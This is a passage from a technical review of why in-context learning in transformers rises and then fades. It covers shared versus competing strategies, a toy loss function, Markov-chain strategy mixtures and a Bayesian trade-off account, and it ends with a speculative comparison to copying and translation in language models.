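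*On the way* means that the final strategy needs some of the same parts as the in-context strategy. To test this, the researchers assigned new labels in every prompt, which made recall useless. The network then spent a long time guessing between the two labels. It had learned the in-context strategy much faster on the original data, where recall was also useful. When the researchers gave a new network the second layer from the end of the original run and kept that layer fixed, the new network learned the in-context strategy quickly even with changing labels.

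That second layer might have helped only because the original network had once used the in-context strategy. The researchers therefore trained another network on prompts without a matching image, where only recall works, and used its second layer instead. Layers taken after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences still made in-context learning possible. Earlier layers did not, presumably because they had not developed enough, and neither did later ones, probably because they had become too specialised. This is the best evidence for cooperation, since the in-context strategy had not shaped those layers.

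In-context learning, the temporary strategy, benefited from the development of recall, the final one, but was not a necessary step towards it. When the researchers prevented the first layer from attending to the preceding position, in-context learning never appeared, but recall developed almost as usual.

Because the temporary strategy is learned faster, it has time to appear before the final one is complete. Singh and colleagues took networks trained only on recall and continued training them on the original data. Networks with little recall training went through a brief in-context stage, while those with more never did. A network that had only 1,600 kinds of character to learn, with five drawings of each, also skipped this stage. The researchers suspect it learned to recall the labels too quickly for the in-context strategy to appear.

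The effect also depends on the architecture. In two-layer networks without feedforward blocks, in-context learning appeared with only one of the three position encodings tested. With feedforward blocks and five drawings per character, in-context learning disappeared and later returned, so even the recall strategy may not always last.

### A loss function with the same behaviour

Singh and colleagues also wrote down a much simpler learning problem in which one strategy rises and then vanishes. Gradient descent adjusts four lists of numbers, **a**, **b**, **c** and **d**, to minimise

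```
loss = (L1 + μ) · L2 + α‖a ⊗ d‖²

L1 = ‖a*⊗b*⊗c* − a⊗b⊗c‖²
L2 = ‖d*⊗b*⊗c* − d⊗b⊗c‖²
```

The stars mark the correct values, which stay fixed. Strategy 1, the in-context strategy, consists of **a**, **b** and **c** and has error *L*₁. Strategy 2, recall, consists of **d**, **b** and **c** and has error *L*₂. The lists **b** and **c** represent the shared second layer, while **a** and **d** represent the two ways of using the first layer.

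The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the others, so an error in any list makes the whole product wrong. The double bars with the exponent 2 stand for the sum of the squares of all these products. In their simulation, the researchers divided this sum by the number of products. The constant μ determines how much worse strategy 1 is than strategy 2 when the network has fully learned each, and α is the strength of the competition. In the main simulation, μ and α were both 0.1. The lists **a**, **b** and **c** had 20 numbers each, and **d** had 160.

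Suppose for simplicity that both errors start at 1. Leaving the competition term aside, the loss is 1.1 × 1 = 1.1. Because the formula multiplies the two errors, the push to improve each strategy depends on how bad the other still is:

push on strategy 1 ∝ *L*₂, and push on strategy 2 ∝ *L*₁ + μ.

At first both pushes are strong and both improve **b** and **c**, which is how the strategies cooperate. But *L*₂ averages eight times as many products as *L*₁, so each number in **d** gets only about an eighth of the push that each number in **a** gets. The network therefore completes strategy 1 first. With *L*₁ at 0 and *L*₂ still at 1, the loss is 0.1.

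The push on strategy 2 is now eleven times weaker than at the start, because *L*₁ + μ has dropped from 1.1 to 0.1. Some push remains because μ is above zero. Since **b** and **c** are already correct, only **d** still has to form, which it does slowly.

As *L*₂ approaches 0, the push that kept **a** in place also approaches 0. Meanwhile, the competition term, α‖**a**‖²‖**d**‖², has grown along with **d**. It can reach zero only if all the entries of **a** or all the entries of **d** are zero. Shrinking **d** would raise *L*₂ again, but shrinking **a** no longer raises the loss, so **a** falls to zero and strategy 1 vanishes. *L*₁ rises again, but the formula multiplies it by *L*₂, which is now 0, and the total loss ends at 0.

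Singh and colleagues built both the sharing and the competition into this formula, so the rise and fall of strategy 1 is not independent evidence that real networks work this way. In the simulation, strategy 2 also gets slightly worse for a short time when strategy 1 is nearly complete, an effect they did not build in. When they looked again at the real transformer's loss, they found a similar bump, though they do not fully understand its cause.

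### How to make the first strategy last

If μ is 0, the push on strategy 2 disappears once strategy 1 is complete. The competition term then drives **d**, rather than **a**, to zero, and strategy 1 stays. A strategy that the network learns faster should therefore last if it also does at least as well in the end.

In the image task, the in-context strategy is probably at a disadvantage because it has to match two different drawings of the same character, while recall matches a drawing to a label that never varies. Singh and colleagues removed this difference by making the matching image in the prompt identical to the new one. In-context learning then appeared and lasted, and the score with swapped labels rose to 100% and stayed there. The same change worked in 12-layer models with the 2023 set-up, but the ability fades so slowly in those models that even the unchanged run had not lost it completely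 by the end.

The experiment shows that the data can determine which strategy lasts, but identical images may also make the in-context strategy easier to learn. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) found that repetition in the training data speeds up learning on an in-context task. Using identical images could therefore have affected which strategy lasted by changing how quickly the model learned the in-context strategy, as well as how well that strategy finally performed.

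### Four strategies for Markov chains

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues attributed the loss of in-context learning to competition alone. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from a fixed set of 4 to 2,048 Markov chains. The model could either estimate the transition probabilities from the current sequence (inference) or memorise the chains and identify which one produced the sequence (retrieval). Either method can use unigrams or bigrams, so there are four strategies.

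To see how they differ, suppose the model has memorised two chains with two states each. One chain stays in its current state 90% of the time, and the other switches 90% of the time. The first chain has produced the sequence 1 1 1, so the true probability that state 1 comes next is 90%.

| Strategy | Basis of the prediction | Predicted probability of state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram inference | How often each state has occurred | 100% |
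| Bigram inference | What has followed the current state | 75% |
| Unigram retrieval | Memorised chains, weighted by how well their state frequencies fit | 50% |
| Bigram retrieval | Memorised chains, weighted by how well their transitions fit | 89% |

Unigram retrieval doesn't help here because both chains spend half their time in each state. Bigram retrieval comes closest because staying in the same state twice has a probability of 0.81 under the first chain and 0.01 under the second, so it gives the first chain 99% of the weight. If the sequence came from a new chain, bigram retrieval would have no suitable chain to retrieve, but the estimate from bigram inference would improve as the sequence grew.

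To find out which strategies a checkpoint used, Park and colleagues approximated its predictions by a weighted average:

model ≈ *w*₁ × unigram inference + *w*₂ × bigram inference + *w*₃ × unigram retrieval + *w*₄ × bigram retrieval.

The fit used non-negative weights that added up to 1 and minimized the squared difference from the model's probabilities. It was almost perfect. With 64 chains, the largest weight moved from unigram inference to bigram inference, then after about 1,000 steps began to move slowly to bigram retrieval. During this last change, predictions for the training chains kept improving while those for new chains got worse. Weights fitted only to the training chains correctly predicted this decline.

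Their explanation is that bigram retrieval does better on the training chains but takes longer to learn, so it gradually replaces the strategy that also works on new chains. This matches the third condition of Singh and colleagues, but it does not explain why the temporary strategy should benefit from the one that replaces it.

A good fit shows that the mixture describes the model's outputs, but the network may not contain four separate strategies. Park and colleagues therefore tried to reconstruct chains from individual neurons. In a model trained on four chains, the average mismatch was 0.09 for the training chains and 0.17 for new ones, which is good evidence of memorisation. In a model trained on 64 chains, the mismatches were 0.11 and 0.13, a much smaller difference.

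In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced the parts of the network behind each strategy in the same task. Bigram inference uses the same two steps as the bigram rule in Edelman and colleagues' transformers. Bigram retrieval shares the first step, attending to the previous state, but its second layer averages over the whole sequence to form a summary that identifies the chain. When the researchers replaced this summary with one from another chain, the model's predictions followed that chain.

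The two strategies share the first layer here, whereas in the image task they shared the second. Sharing may therefore be common even if the shared part varies. In the image task, experiments with fixed layers showed that one strategy speeds up the other, but a shared layer alone does not prove that this also happens here.

Gibson and colleagues also tested the idea of a race. With fewer than about 94 chains, the network went straight from unigram inference to retrieval and never reached bigram inference. With more chains, bigram inference appeared and later gave way to retrieval, unless there were more than roughly 7,000 chains (an extrapolated limit). When they slowed down only the learning of bigram inference, the 94-chain threshold roughly doubled. Slowing it changed only the speed of learning, not what the network could compute, so the result is strong evidence that speed can decide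 which strategy appears. When they made memorisation easier by telling the network which chain it was looking at, the threshold rose about tenfold.

### An explanation without shared parts

The same rise and fall could come from a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, with no need for shared parts. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, treat training as a gradual weighing of evidence between a simple strategy that generalises and a complex one that memorises. In simplified notation,

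log odds of memorising = *k* × *N*ʳ × (loss advantage of memorising) − (penalty for its extra complexity),

where *N* is the amount of training, *k* is a positive constant and *r* lies between 0 and 1. Early on, the penalty is larger and the model generalises. As *N* grows, the first term overtakes it. If *r* is 0.5, for example, doubling the penalty makes the switch come four times as late.

With only three fitted constants per setting, this account predicted transformers' outputs very closely on three kinds of task. In linear regression, it explained 97% of the variance on average. It also correctly predicted that the time until the switch grows more than proportionally with the number of training tasks.

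The experiment with identical images fits both accounts. If recall no longer has a lower loss, the log odds never favour it. The results with changing labels are harder to explain as a trade-off. In-context learning was the only useful strategy in that experiment, yet the network learned it more slowly. Using a second layer from a network trained only on recall removed the delay. The account in which the two strategies share parts explains this directly. Both accounts can be true, since Wurgaft and colleagues predict a model's behaviour without looking at its weights.

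### Does this apply to copying and translation?

No experiment has tested whether copying and translation cooperate in this way, so any comparison with the image task is analysis, not a finding. In the image task, both strategies answer all the training prompts correctly, and the change shows only in special tests. But copying is usually wrong in translation, so a shift away from it visibly changes the errors.

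Another difference is that the early strategy disappears in the image task, because the heads in the first layer stop doing what it requires. In the translation model, Körner and colleagues found that the layers that promote copying keep doing so, and that copying becomes more selective. A network with 24 layers has more room for both strategies, and copying still helps predict ordinary text.

In the simplified loss, this would correspond to a very small α. If α were 0 and μ were above 0, nothing would push **a** to zero after strategy 2 had formed, so both strategies would remain. But the formula would still leave out what matters most in translation, which is that copying suits only some prompts, so the model has to learn when to copy.

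Copying meets two of the three conditions fairly well: it is useful in ordinary text, and models learn it before translation. It is uncertain whether copying is also a step toward translation. Körner and colleagues found that every combination with the final model's bottom layers translated somewhat better than the unchanged checkpoint. Those layers also contain the weights that control copying, so the two strategies may share parts. But ten layers could just as well contain separate parts for each, and when Feucht and colleagues disabled copying heads in finished models, the models could still translate.

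The weights in layers 6 to 9 may be a closer parallel to the first layer in the image task, which took on a new role as the final strategy developed. The weights' effect on copying changed at about 20 billion tokens, and Körner and colleagues note that the translation mechanism was largely complete by then. The similarity is only in timing, since nobody has shown that translation uses those weights.

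The direction of the help probably differs too. In the image task, developing recall made in-context learning easier. Copying does not seem to need such help from translation, because models trained almost entirely on English also learn to copy early. In the experiment by Şahin and colleagues, weaker copying did not noticeably delay translation, but the two could still share parts. Blocking in-context learning in the image task also had little effect on recall, even though those two strategies shared an entire layer.
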